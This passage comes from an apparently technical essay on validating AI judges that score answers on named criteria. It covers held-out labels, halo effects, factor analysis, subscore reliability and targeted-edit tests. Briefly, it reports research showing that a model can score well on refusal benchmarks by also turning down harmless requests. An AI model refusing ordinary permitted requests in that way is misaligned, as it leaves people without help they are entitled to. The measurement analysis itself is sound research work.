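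The audit also gives no human ceilings for these sets, so the table shows only half of the calculation. Chen and colleagues trained the predictors on each set's own labels. They could apply a predictor to a different set in only two cases, and its chance-corrected agreement there was just 0.16 and 0.11. A judge that has never seen a dataset may therefore not have picked up its quirks. The danger is greater when a developer fits the judge's prompt or weights to the labels, because the judge can then pick them up too.

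A developer can run this check on proxy labels for each criterion. The predictor should see the same input as the judge, because pairs and single answers reveal different cues. For example, if the better answer in each pair is always the shorter one, a predictor that sees both can use that pattern even when no particular length marks a good answer. On MT-Bench, the choice between single answers and pairs mattered less than Chen and colleagues imply, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.30 for single answers and 0.35 for pairs.

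Labels based on how an item was made can be sound if that process determines the right answer. Dietz and colleagues describe a search test at the design company Canva, in which a model invents a document and then a query from someone trying to find it again. The right result is that document. Canva then tests promising changes on real users, which would probably reveal any flaw in the invented data.

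### Other models as raters

Researchers without suitable human ratings sometimes use ratings from other models instead. Huang and colleagues did this to check that their nine criteria captured good emotional support rather than the main judge's preferences. They gave four models 50 conversations, without the rubric, and asked each for a single empathy score from 1 to 10. The average of the four models' scores correlated at 0.748 with the average of the judge's nine criterion scores.

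That is reasonable evidence about the total, because models that had not seen the rubric also tended to rate conversations with a high rubric average as empathetic. But it is weaker evidence than four independent raters would provide. Claude Opus 4.7, which is from the same model family as the judge, had the highest correlation, at 0.726. GPT-5.4 Pro had 0.640 but returned usable scores for only 27 of the 50 conversations. Qwen3.5 had 0.673 and DeepSeek-V3 had 0.474.

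The check doesn't test the judge's scores on the nine individual criteria. If the judge had swapped its advice restraint and safety scores in every conversation, its averages and the correlation would have been the same.

Other results in the same paper show that an average can hide both a badly scored criterion and a large change in a single criterion. In a separate comparison, the main judge's scores on the criterion "trait contradiction severity" had a correlation of −0.375 with GPT-5.4's. At least one judge must have been scoring it badly, perhaps by reading the scale backward. Huang and colleagues dropped this criterion from their main rubric, but the nine-criterion average that correlated 0.748 with the outside scores included it. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, advice restraint fell by 2.44 points while the nine-criterion average fell by only 0.32.

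A judge's total score can also agree with human ratings better than its score on a single criterion does. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) compared several judges with human ratings of communication skills on three criteria. The highest correlation any judge reached was 0.774 for the total, 0.799 for "Empower", 0.698 for "Empathy" and 0.598 for "Explicit". The lower correlation for "Explicit" could be found only because people had rated each criterion separately.

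Huang and colleagues also compared their rubric with ratings from participants in 65 real support conversations. The table shows how closely the average rubric score, excluding the faulty criterion, followed each rating.

| Participants' rating | Correlation with the rubric average |
|---|---|
| Supporter's rating of how relevant their own replies were | 0.40 |
| Seeker's rating of how relevant the replies were | 0.30 |
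| Seeker's rating of the supporter's empathy | 0.17 |
| Fall in the intensity of the seeker's emotion | 0.06 |

On a similar sample from the same collection, the scores of three other model judges correlated between 0.75 and 0.85 with those of the main judge. The models' scores correlated far more strongly with one another than with the ratings given by the people in the conversations. Part of the difference arises because participants mostly gave ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5, which left little variation to predict.

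Huang and colleagues argue that human ratings are a poor standard here anyway, because two people's ratings of such conversations typically correlate only 0.3 to 0.5. But an average can be useful even when individuals agree little. If two people's ratings correlate 0.4, the average of ten people's ratings has a reliability of about 0.87, although it may hide real differences between groups of people. Huang and colleagues do not regard the model raters as a replacement for human ones, and they plan to collect human ratings.

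### What judges' agreement can establish without labels

Disagreement between judges limits how accurate they can be, even when nobody knows the right answers. If two judges give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, one of them is wrong. If they agree on 68 percent of answers, their error rates add up to at least 32 percent, so at least one of them is right no more than 84 percent of the time. This limit holds regardless of why they make mistakes.

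High agreement does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, since both judges can make the same mistake. Estimating accuracy from agreement requires an assumption about how the judges' errors are related. The simplest case has three judges whose errors are independent. Suppose also that half of the answers meet the criterion, that each judge passes half of all the answers, and that every judge does better than guessing.

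Count a pass as +1 and a fail as −1. A judge's accuracy parameter, $a$, is the average product of its verdict and the correct one. It equals twice the share of correct verdicts minus 1, so a judge that is right 80 percent of the time has an $a$ of 0.6. The agreement between judges 1 and 2, $c_{12}$, is the average product of their two verdicts. With independent errors,

$$c_{12} = a_1a_2, \qquad c_{13} = a_1a_3, \qquad c_{23} = a_2a_3$$

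Multiplying $c_{12}$ by $c_{13}$ and dividing by $c_{23}$ leaves $a_1^2$, so

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

If all three judges have a true $a$ of 0.6, each pairwise agreement is 0.36, and the formula correctly returns 0.6. Suppose instead any two judges share half their mistakes. Each judge is still right 80 percent of the time, but the pairwise agreements rise to 0.6 and the estimate rises to 0.77, which corresponds to being right 89 percent of the time.

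The errors are worse when only two of the judges are related. In every row of this table, each of the three judges is actually right 80 percent of the time.

| Judges that share errors | $c_{12}$ | $c_{13}$ | $c_{23}$ | Estimate for judge 1 | Estimate for judges 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 73% | 89% |
| All three | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 89% | 89% |

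In the middle row, a developer would discard the independent judge and keep the two related ones. A fourth judge can help detect the shared errors, because different sets of three would give different estimates for the same judge. But if all four shared errors to the same extent, every agreement would be 0.6 and every estimate would be the same incorrect 89 percent, so the fourth judge would not help.

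The formula also can't show which quality the judges are assessing. If three judges assess clarity but call it "accuracy", the formula estimates how often they are right about clarity.

Agreement may also come from how researchers set up a comparison. In *TimeSeriesExamAgent*, Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues (2026) had panels of three models rate exam questions on criteria such as specificity and answerability. They drew different panels from a pool of five models, found moderate to high agreement between most panels, and concluded that the choice of models did not bias the results. But any two of these panels share at least one model. If each panel averages its members' scores, and the five models' scores are equally spread out, the correlation between two different panels would average 0.56 even if the models' scores were unrelated.

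Huang and colleagues tested another possible source of false agreement, biases shared by models trained around the same time. On 30 conversations, they compared their main judge with five OpenAI models released between April 2024 and April 2025. Agreement depended on how capable the older model was and did not change suddenly at a particular date. They take this as a sign that better judges detect something real. The result counts against an explanation based only on when the models were trained, but more capable models could also develop the same mistaken preferences.

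### Keeping the labels independent

The standard protection against tuning is a held-out set, which is a group of human ratings that the developer sets aside before writing the rubric and uses only to test the final version. On those ratings, the winning rubric's agreement in the earlier example with 20 rubrics would fall from about 82 percent back to around 70. The held-out set has to be large enough to show such a drop. Many held-out sets in Wahi's projects had only four to eight cases, so a single case could change the result by 12 to 25 percentage points.

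Ratings held out of tuning may still be in the judge's training data. If the ratings are public, the model may have memorized them, so Dietz and colleagues recommend collecting fresh labels on new topics. Even carefully protected overall ratings test only the composite score.

To avoid shared leniency, developers can use separate model families to write the outputs, supply any model-written labels and do the judging. Chen and colleagues similarly separated the models in their edit experiment and had people decide whether each edit changed the correct answer. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one model family for evaluation, or taking a majority vote among several judges and excluding any judge related to the system being scored. Neither arrangement guarantees that the models' errors are independent, since different companies train their models on much of the same text. Pombal and colleagues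 found that combining several judges reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

Blind labeling keeps the judge from influencing human labels. Raters should not know which system wrote an answer, what instruction produced it or how the judge scored it. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first tended to go along with it, even when it was clearly wrong. If raters have to check a model's labels rather than write their own, a developer can plant some wrong labels and count how many the raters catch.

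Chen and colleagues designed a stricter way to blind the overclaiming labels. Three people would independently rate one sentence at a time, together with its evidence, in shuffled order and with no sign of which side of a pair it came from. The majority verdict would become the label. Raters could then no longer use the length of a whole answer as a clue. The researchers have not yet collected these labels, so nobody knows how much the original ones overstate judges' accuracy.

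Blinding raters to a text's source can't remove a preference for long answers that they share with the judge, because the raters still see the text.

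## Whether criterion scores differ from one general impression

Even without human ratings for each criterion, a developer can check whether a model's scores for accuracy, completeness and clarity reflect more than one overall impression. If they don't, the differences between scores such as 5, 3 and 4 are mostly noise, and a writer can't rely on them to decide what to improve.

### Halo and real overlap

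The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in human ratings in 1920. A teacher who admires an essay's argument may also give its grammar a higher score without checking it closely, and one strong impression may likewise raise every score a model judge gives. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges score one criterion at a time. It cites studies of the halo effect in people and of related effects in models, including work by Hu and colleagues.

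High correlations between criterion scores suggest halo but don't prove it, because good essays tend to be good in several ways. Real overlap can be very strong. On the university exam that Meijer and colleagues divided into factual knowledge and conceptual understanding, the two subscores correlated 0.54, although the questions were multiple-choice, so no rater's impression could have affected them. Correcting for noise, by dividing 0.54 by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (0.52 and 0.58), raises the correlation to about 0.98, which means the two subscores measured almost the same thing.

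Correlations between criterion scores also depend on the choice of texts. If a developer mixes beginners' essays with professional writing, scores for nearly every pair of qualities will correlate strongly. The same judge's scores will correlate less when the essays are all of a similar standard.

Human criterion scores can also differ little from an overall score. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) used 140 essays, nearly all by Asian learners of English. Eighty trained raters had scored every essay, first overall and then on ten criteria. Bannò and colleagues kept the 12 raters whose scores were consistent on every criterion and combined their scores with a statistical model that adjusts for harsh and lenient raters. The combined overall score had a rank correlation of 0.993 with complexity of language, 0.982 with logicality and 0.976 with willingness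 to communicate. The correlations are this high partly because combining 12 raters' scores averages out noise and partly because the qualities are related, but scoring the essay overall first also makes it more likely that the general impression will influence the criterion scores (a halo effect).

They then asked three models and the human raters to score either the named criterion or the essay as a whole. The table shows how well each set of scores matched the combined human scores for the criterion.

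| Rater and question | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, asked about the criterion | 0.848 | 0.810 | 0.340 |
| GPT-4.1, asked for an overall score | 0.927 | 0.921 | 0.910 |
| Qwen 2.5, asked about the criterion | 0.753 | 0.769 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5, asked for an overall score | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.754 |
| Llama 3.1, asked about the criterion | 0.814 | 0.824 | 0.554 |
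| Llama 3.1, asked for an overall score | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.724 |
| One human, asked about the criterion | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.696 |
| One human, asked for an overall score | 0.763 | 0.762 | 0.750 |

GPT-4.1's overall score correlated better with all three sets of criterion labels than its scores for those criteria did. A developer who selected judges by this correlation would pick one that ignored the criteria. Llama was a partial exception, doing better on complexity and logicality when asked about them. Still, GPT-4.1's result shows that even a correlation of 0.9 with direct human labels may reflect only a good general impression.

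### Two criteria and two judges

Campbell and Fiske's remedy was to look at several correlations together in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which needs at least two qualities and two ways of measuring each. Here two judges score the same answers for accuracy and clarity. The figures are invented, and those in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Judge 1, accuracy | Judge 1, clarity | Judge 2, accuracy | Judge 2, clarity |
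|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, accuracy | (0.90) | | | |
| Judge 1, clarity | 0.80 | (0.90) | | |
| Judge 2, accuracy | 0.55 | 0.50 | (0.90) | |
| Judge 2, clarity | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.80 | (0.90) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a study of ergonomic assessments, restates the rules for reading such a table. The reliabilities should be the highest figures, and here they are. The two judges' scores for the same criterion should correlate well, and the correlation of 0.55 looks like respectable evidence that both measure accuracy.

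That figure should also exceed the correlation between one judge's accuracy score and the other's clarity score, which is 0.50. It does so by only 0.05, which is how much the agreement on "accuracy" would have fallen if someone had switched the labels on Judge 2's accuracy and clarity columns.

Finally, 0.55 should exceed the correlation between different criteria within one judge, but that correlation is 0.80. Each judge's accuracy score follows the same judge's clarity score far more closely than it follows the other judge's accuracy score.

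If each score is a sum of unrelated parts, the correlations show how much of its variance each part supplies:

- 0.50 is common to both criteria and both judges. It includes the real overlap between accuracy and clarity in the answers, and any halo that the judges share.
- 0.05 (0.55 minus 0.50) is what both judges detect in one criterion but not the other.
- 0.30 (0.80 minus 0.50) is one judge's private opinion of the answer, which moves both of its scores.
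- The remaining 0.15 is noise, at 0.10, plus 0.05 for the judge's own way of reading the criterion.

The 0.30 is the table's best evidence of halo, because the second judge doesn't share whatever causes it. The table can't show how much of the 0.50 is real overlap and how much is shared halo.

The same figures bear on the profile claim. A developer who wants to know whether an answer needs work on accuracy or clarity cares about the gap between the two scores. The correlation between the two judges' gaps is

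$$\frac{\text{same criterion across judges} - \text{different criteria across judges}}{1 - \text{different criteria within a judge}} = \frac{0.55 - 0.50}{1 - 0.80} = 0.25$$

So the judges agree slightly about which answers are more accurate than clear. With 100 answers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation between their gaps would run from about 0.06 to 0.43. If the three correlations had been 0.75, 0.45 and 0.55, the gaps would have correlated at 0.67, a much better basis for advice.

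The second judge should come from a different model family, because a shared method alone can raise correlations. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to tests of AI models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept, such as reasoning or refusing harmful requests, ranked the models similarly.

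The researchers compared how well a shared concept and a shared scoring format predict that two benchmarks will produce similar rankings. When they divided the benchmarks into two formats, those scored by a model judge and all others, a shared format strongly predicted similar rankings (a regression coefficient of 0.526), and a shared concept did not (−0.058). When they used three formats, a shared concept also predicted similar rankings, but less strongly than a shared format (0.138 against 0.275). The judge may not be the only cause of the format effect, because the benchmarks that use one also ask open-ended questions.

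Desai and colleagues also found that refusal and over-refusal separated clearly. Researchers built tests of over-refusal because a model can score well on refusal by turning down harmless requests too. Models that scored higher on refusal did tend to score lower on over-refusal.

### What factor analysis adds

The table becomes hard to read as it grows, and three judges and ten criteria already produce 435 correlations. Factor analysis tries to account for all of them with a few unobserved dimensions, called factors. It gives each score a loading on each factor. In the simplest version, the loading is the correlation between the score and the factor.

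*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analyzed 12,000 judgments in which GPT-4o compared chatbot answers on five criteria. The researchers found three factors and named them quality, accuracy and brevity.

| Criterion | "Quality" | "Accuracy" | "Brevity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.809 | 0.574 | 0.103 |
| Completeness | 0.839 | 0.359 | −0.308 |
| Style | 0.805 | 0.332 | −0.327 |
| Conciseness | −0.103 | −0.023 | 0.598 |
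| Safety | 0.097 | 0.179 | −0.020 |

The correlation that the factors imply between two criteria is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. For correctness and completeness, that is 0.809 × 0.839 + 0.574 × 0.359 − 0.103 × 0.308, or 0.85. For correctness and conciseness, it is −0.03. The judge's scores for conciseness therefore added separate information, but its scores for correctness, completeness and style mostly repeated one another. The three factors together explain only 4 percent of the variance in safety scores, perhaps because few of the questions raised a safety issue.

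Some of the same researchers repeated the exercise with four judges in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. The judges compared answers to 500 difficult questions from real chatbot users and gave all five criterion verdicts in one response. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, although the prompt included an instruction not to mix them, with the example that completeness is irrelevant when judging correctness.

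That figure overstates halo for two reasons. The answers in the main comparison came from models ranging from a 125-million-parameter system from 2022 to GPT-4, and a very weak model writes answers that are bad in every way. The rubric also linked correctness and conciseness by stating that short answers typically score higher on both. But the criteria also overlapped heavily in another comparison, which used newer models, none of them that weak, so the range of models can't be the whole explanation.

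The researchers also report the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, a single measure of how much the criteria overlap. It divides the average correlation between scores for different criteria by the typical correlation between scores for the same criterion on different questions. If those are 0.54 and 0.60, the ratio is 0.90, which is above the usual limit of 0.85 and suggests that the criteria overlap too much. Because every score comes from one judge, real overlap and halo both raise the ratio.

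Completeness, correctness and style also had internal consistency coefficients of about 0.90 or more for every judge. A general impression alone can produce this result, since a judge that favors one model's answers will score them consistently high on every criterion. Conciseness was consistent and distinct, but it had little effect on the judges' choice of overall winner.

Factor analysis shows which scores move together but not why. One dominant factor could come from halo, from real overlap between the criteria or from a poor choice of texts. Researchers also name the factors themselves. In the table above, the "accuracy" factor also includes a good deal of completeness and style. Swapping the judge's correctness and completeness scores would only exchange two row labels.

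### Halo in 12 essay judges

Measuring halo requires removing the correlation that the essays' quality explains and examining what is left. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this for 12 judges from four providers, including several versions of Claude, Amazon's Nova and Meta's Llama. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses before collecting the data. The main set contained 977 Portuguese essays by Brazilian students preparing for a national exam. Each judge scored every essay three times on the exam's five criteria.

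The analysis starts with a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for separating the quality of an essay from the severity of its rater. It predicts the odds that a score will be in category $k$ rather than the one below it:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of essay $n$, $\alpha_j$ is the severity of judge $j$, $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of criterion $d$, $\rho_r$ allows for differences between repeated runs, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of reaching category $k$. Each essay has a single quality value for all judges and criteria.

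The model gives an expected score for every judge, essay and criterion, and the residual is the actual score minus the expected one. Suppose a judge's expected score for an essay is 120 out of 200 on each of the five criteria. If the judge gives 160 on all five, every residual is +40. If the judge gives 160 for grammar and 80 for argument, those two residuals have opposite signs. Residual halo is the average correlation between residuals across the ten pairs of criteria, after the residuals are scaled to a common spread. It is high when a judge that scores an essay higher than expected on one criterion tends to do the same on the others.

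Before the correction, the average correlation between a judge's criterion scores was between 0.48 and 0.79, depending on the judge. After it, residual halo was between 0.15 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.26. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the lowest values and Nova 2 Lite had the highest.

Two things can still distort the measure. If all the judges share a mistaken general impression of an essay, the model treats that impression as the essay's quality and removes it. If one judge assesses an essay's overall quality more accurately than the rest, its residuals all have the same sign and count as halo.

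#### A comparison that reversed

Sunkavalli had predicted that judges would show more halo than trained people. The Brazilian data had no scores for individual raters, so the human figures came from sets 7 and 8 of a widely used collection of English school essays. Two trained raters had scored every essay in these sets on separate traits. The raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on set 7 and about 0.26 on set 8, or 0.148 when pooled. The judges' mean exceeded the pooled figure by 0.116, just over the 0.10 margin set in advance.

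This compared judges scoring Portuguese essays with people scoring English essays on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters and put everyone's scores for each set into one model, and the result reversed.

| Comparison | Judges' residual halo | Human raters' residual halo |
|---|---|---|
| Judges on Portuguese essays, people on English ones | mean 0.26 (0.15 to 0.49) | 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7, 0.26 on set 8 |
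| Both on English set 7 | median 0.19 (0.07 to 0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Both on English set 8 | median 0.37 (0.27 to 0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On set 7, no judge had more halo than either person. On set 8, two judges fell between the two people and the rest were below both.

The human figures rose steeply even though the raters and their scores were the same, probably because the model estimates an essay's quality from everyone it includes. When it includes only two people, their shared impression largely defines the essay's quality, and little of that impression remains in the residuals. When many judges are added, the estimate moves toward their view, and a person who disagrees with them about an essay has residuals that all have the same sign. If that is right, the second comparison may favor the judges.

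Sunkavalli regards the human comparison as unresolved until someone registers and runs a study in which judges and people score the same essays on the same traits. Sunkavalli also admits that the second check, which led to the reversal, followed a reviewer's objection to a positive result, and that a clear negative result might never have prompted one. The study supports a narrower conclusion, that there is no credible evidence that these judges show more halo than trained raters. All 12 judges predate the current leading models.

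#### Scoring each criterion in a separate call

Sunkavalli also tested whether scoring each criterion in a separate call reduces halo. Six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 of the Portuguese essays with one call per criterion. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Sunkavalli added this test after registration, so it is exploratory, but the fall is large and both sets of scores cover the same essays.

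*When Judgment Becomes Noise* also scored three of its five criteria one at a time. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed much the same. The researchers conclude that their findings don't depend on scoring everything at once. A stable ranking is weak support for that, because the halo effect could shrink without changing the order of the chatbots.

Less halo doesn't necessarily mean better scores, since a judge that gave random scores would have no halo. Bannò and colleagues' models scored each criterion in a separate call, but GPT-4.1's scores for willingness to communicate correlated only 0.340 with the human ones. Separate calls prevent one written score from influencing the next, but the judge reads the whole text each time and can form the same general impression.

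### Strengths and weaknesses within one essay

Bannò and colleagues proposed a test that a judge can't pass with only a general impression of each essay. It measures whether the judge can tell that logicality, for example, is a particular essay's weak point, rather than whether the judge ranks essays correctly on logicality.

The method first converts the scores for each criterion to standard units, so that 0 is the average essay and 1 is one standard deviation above it. It then subtracts each criterion score from the essay's average across all ten criteria. If an essay's average is 0.2 and its logicality score is −1.0, the gap is 1.2. The essay counts as weak in logicality if that gap is at least one standard deviation of all the essays' logicality gaps, and strengths work the same way in the other direction. A judge that used its overall impression as the score for all ten criteria would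 have gaps of zero and could identify no weakness, even if its scores for every criterion correlated above 0.9 with the human labels.

The measure is an F-score from 0 to 100 that penalizes false alarms more than missed cases, because wrong advice misleads a student. A system that flagged every essay would score about 12.

| | Finding weaknesses | Finding strengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
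| Qwen 2.5 | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| One human rater | 31.4 | 34.6 |

The models did about as well as a single trained rater, but the average of two raters beat them all. The models' success varied greatly by criterion. GPT-4.1 scored 74.1 at finding essays strong in complexity, but 16.4 at finding those weak in willingness to communicate, which is close to useless.

These averages are somewhat inflated, because each one uses the cut-off that worked best on the same essays. Also, when a criterion correlates 0.98 with the overall score, the two typically differ by only about 0.2 standard deviations, and the "true" weaknesses in the human data may partly be noise. The test would be more informative on texts with larger differences between criteria.

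### When a criterion score is worth reporting

Testing companies have a stricter way to decide whether a separate score deserves a place in a report. Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed the test that Mary D. Poppins's mathematics subscore passed. A subscore adds value if

$$\text{subscore reliability} > \rho^2 \times \text{total reliability}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total. The left side is the squared correlation between the observed and true subscores. The right side is the squared correlation between the observed total and the true subscore. So the rule asks which observed score follows the true subscore more closely.

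Suppose a judge's completeness score has a reliability of 0.70, its composite score has a reliability of 0.90, and true completeness correlates 0.95 with the true composite. The squared correlation between the composite score and true completeness is then 0.95² × 0.90, or 0.81. That is more than 0.70, so the composite predicts true completeness better than the completeness score does, and the separate score isn't worth reporting. If the true correlation is 0.80, the result is 0.58 and the completeness score is worth reporting. With these reliabilities, the two scores predict true completeness equally well when the true correlation is 0.88.

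Few subscores have added value. In *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, Sinharay (2010) reviewed results from operational tests and ran simulations to find out when they do. According to the conclusions quoted by Meijer and colleagues, subscores from fewer than 10 questions almost never added value, and a subscore needed about 20 questions and had to be sufficiently distinct to have any hope of doing so.

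Wedman and Lyrén (2015), in *Methods for Examining the Psychometric Quality of Subscores*, describe other results from operational tests. On the SAT, a US college admission test, the two section scores added value in 2002 but none of the smaller subtest scores did. No subscore added value on any of six certification tests for educators. Most subscores did add value on a college admission test that Lyrén had studied earlier.

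Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, give figures for two professional exams with six subscores each. On each exam, only two subscores were more accurate than an estimate from the total score. On an exam for medical residents, the first subscore had a reliability of 0.86, against 0.44 for the estimate from the total. The gap was large because this subscore correlated only 0.41 with the rest of the exam after correction for noise. The third subscore had a respectable reliability of 0.73 but correlated 0.97 with the rest, so the total gave a better estimate, at 0.89.

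Whether subscores are judged adequate can depend on the method used. Wedman and Lyrén applied seven methods, including factor analysis, to four versions of a college admission test. The verbal and quantitative section scores were adequate by every method. For the smaller subtests, the results ranged from almost all being adequate to none, depending on the method. They recommend Haberman's method because it has the most solid theoretical basis.

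A developer whose completeness score fails can report only the composite, or can measure completeness with more questions. In the example with a true correlation of 0.95, a standard formula implies that a completeness checklist would have to be about 85 percent longer to match the composite, so a checklist of ten questions would need 19. The added questions have to be new, since repeating the same ones adds no information about completeness.

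A third option is to estimate completeness from a weighted average of its own score and the scores on the other criteria. Sinharay found that such averages added value more often than plain subscores. But they pull the completeness estimate toward the composite, so the estimates differ less across criteria as they become more accurate.

### Reliable scores that mislead

Haberman's test depends on reliability estimates, and these are easy to get wrong for a model judge. The simplest way to estimate reliability is to run the same prompt several times. By that measure, nine of Sunkavalli's 12 judges reached 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. With the setting for random variation at zero, the cheaper judges reached 0.90 to 1.00, and one returned identical scores every time.

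None of this made the scores accurate. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further from the human scores than two trained raters were from each other. Averaging more runs made the scores steadier but left the same errors.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, explains that repeated runs of one prompt measure only the randomness in how a model generates text. To learn how much a score depends on the judge's instructions, a developer has to reword them. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the English rubric, the judges' order from harshest to most lenient changed considerably (a Kendall's tau of 0.56 between the two orders), but it changed much less in Portuguese (0.89).

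Suppose the completeness score has an estimated reliability of 0.95 across repeated runs but only 0.70 across reworded prompts. If the true correlation is 0.95 and the total's reliability is 0.90, the score passes with the first estimate and fails with the second. Inflated reliabilities also help the score pass by making completeness look more distinct than it is. If completeness has an observed correlation of 0.75 with the total of the other criteria, reliabilities of 0.70 for completeness and 0.90 for that total imply a true correlation of 0.94, while reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.98 imply only 0.78.

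Reliability also depends on the answers being scored. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists, and knew the correct marks from how the answers had been built. A standard reliability coefficient, based on how consistently the ten points rank the answers, was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct marks. Even a judge that made no mistakes would therefore have had a reliability of only about 0.52. If the total score's reliability were 0.90, that judge would have failed Haberman's test at any true correlation above 0.76.

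Failing therefore doesn't prove that a judge misreads the answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72 percent, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. The same judge could fail when the answers are similar in quality and pass when they vary more.

A score can also pass these tests while measuring the wrong quality. A "completeness" score that only counts words is perfectly reliable and probably correlates only moderately with accuracy and clarity, so it would easily pass as distinct from them. If a second judge also counted words, the two "completeness" scores would agree strongly in the multitrait-multimethod table, and factor analysis would probably give them a factor of their own. Exposing the error requires changing how complete an answer is without changing its length, or asking people to rate completeness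 directly.

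## Editing one quality at a time

A developer who suspects that a judge's "completeness" score only reflects word count can test this by editing a single answer. In an answer about a medicine, they can replace the warning about side effects with a sentence of the same length that repeats the dose, then run the judge again. The answer is now less complete but no shorter, so the score should fall unless it only reflects word count.

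A targeted edit is meant to change quality on one criterion and leave the others as they were. The full test includes edits for every criterion, and the judge rescores all the criteria after each edit. The test can expose a score that doesn't respond to an edit of its own criterion, or one that changes when only another criterion was edited.

### Edits against criteria

Suppose the developer makes three edited versions of each of 100 answers. One version gives a false dose, one lacks the warning, and one has the same content in tangled sentences. For each edit and each criterion, the developer subtracts the original's score from the edited version's score and averages the result over the 100 answers. On a five-point scale, a good judge might produce these (invented) changes:

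| Edit | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| False dose | −1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Missing warning | −0.1 | −1.4 | 0.0 |
| Tangled sentences | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.2 |

The large changes are on the diagonal, where each edit meets the criterion it targets. Compare a judge that gives every criterion its general impression, and a judge that swaps accuracy and clarity:

| Judge | Edit | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity |
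|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halo | False dose | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Halo | Missing warning | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Halo | Tangled sentences | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Swapped | False dose | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Swapped | Missing warning | 0.0 | −1.4 | −0.1 |
| Swapped | Tangled sentences | −1.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The separate columns show differences between the judges, but the three changes average −0.5 in every row of both tables, so overall ratings of the edited answers couldn't distinguish the judges.

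The whole table is worth reporting because a single number can hide the differences between judges' faults. For example, the share of all movement that falls on the diagonal is 91 percent for the good judge and 33 percent for both of the others, although those two have different faults that need different repairs.

Some of the change in scores is noise. If a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.71, and the average difference over 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.07. An average change of −0.1 could then easily be chance. Rescoring the unedited answers measures this noise.

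### Who decides which way a score should move

The test doesn't require an accuracy label for the original answer, because the developer only has to know that a false dose makes the answer less accurate. The original must score above 1, though, or its score can't drop. This is also a fairly direct test of validity in the causal sense that Borsboom and colleagues proposed.

The developer has to justify the expected direction of each edit's effect. The medicine's leaflet is enough for an edit that introduces a false dose, but people have to compare the two versions when the edit changes clarity.

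A model is a poor choice for checking the edits because it may miss the same changes as the judge. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem while preparing their edits to scientific claims. In an early version, an edit meant to make a claim go further counted only if a checking model agreed that it did. The model rejected all 12 of the edits that made a claim more certain, and each time its response identified the change but treated it as unimportant. A filter like this keeps only the changes that a model can detect. If a judge detects 30 of 100 real changes and the filter keeps only those 30, the judge's measured detection rate will be 100% instead of 30%.

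### Eighteen edits and eleven criteria

Researchers used targeted edits to test older automatic metrics before they used them to test model judges. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) wrote 34 edit templates for 18 criteria and used them to test 25 metrics in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*. Some of the metrics that correlated best with human ratings failed to detect an added "not" or a changed name in a translation.

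Those metrics mostly gave each text one overall score. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to judges that score named criteria. It began with ordinary correlations on SummEval, a set of news summaries that people had rated on four criteria. Prometheus, in the last row, is an open model trained specifically for evaluation.

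| Judge | Fluency | Coherence | Relevance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Prometheus | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Hu and colleagues compared every model score with every human score and found that GPT-3.5's scores for one criterion could correlate better with human scores for a different criterion than for the same one. GPT-3.5's four scores also correlated more strongly with one another than the human scores did. GPT-4 agreed better with people on average but seemed to confuse the criteria more, so its figures may be weaker evidence for the four separate scores than they appear.

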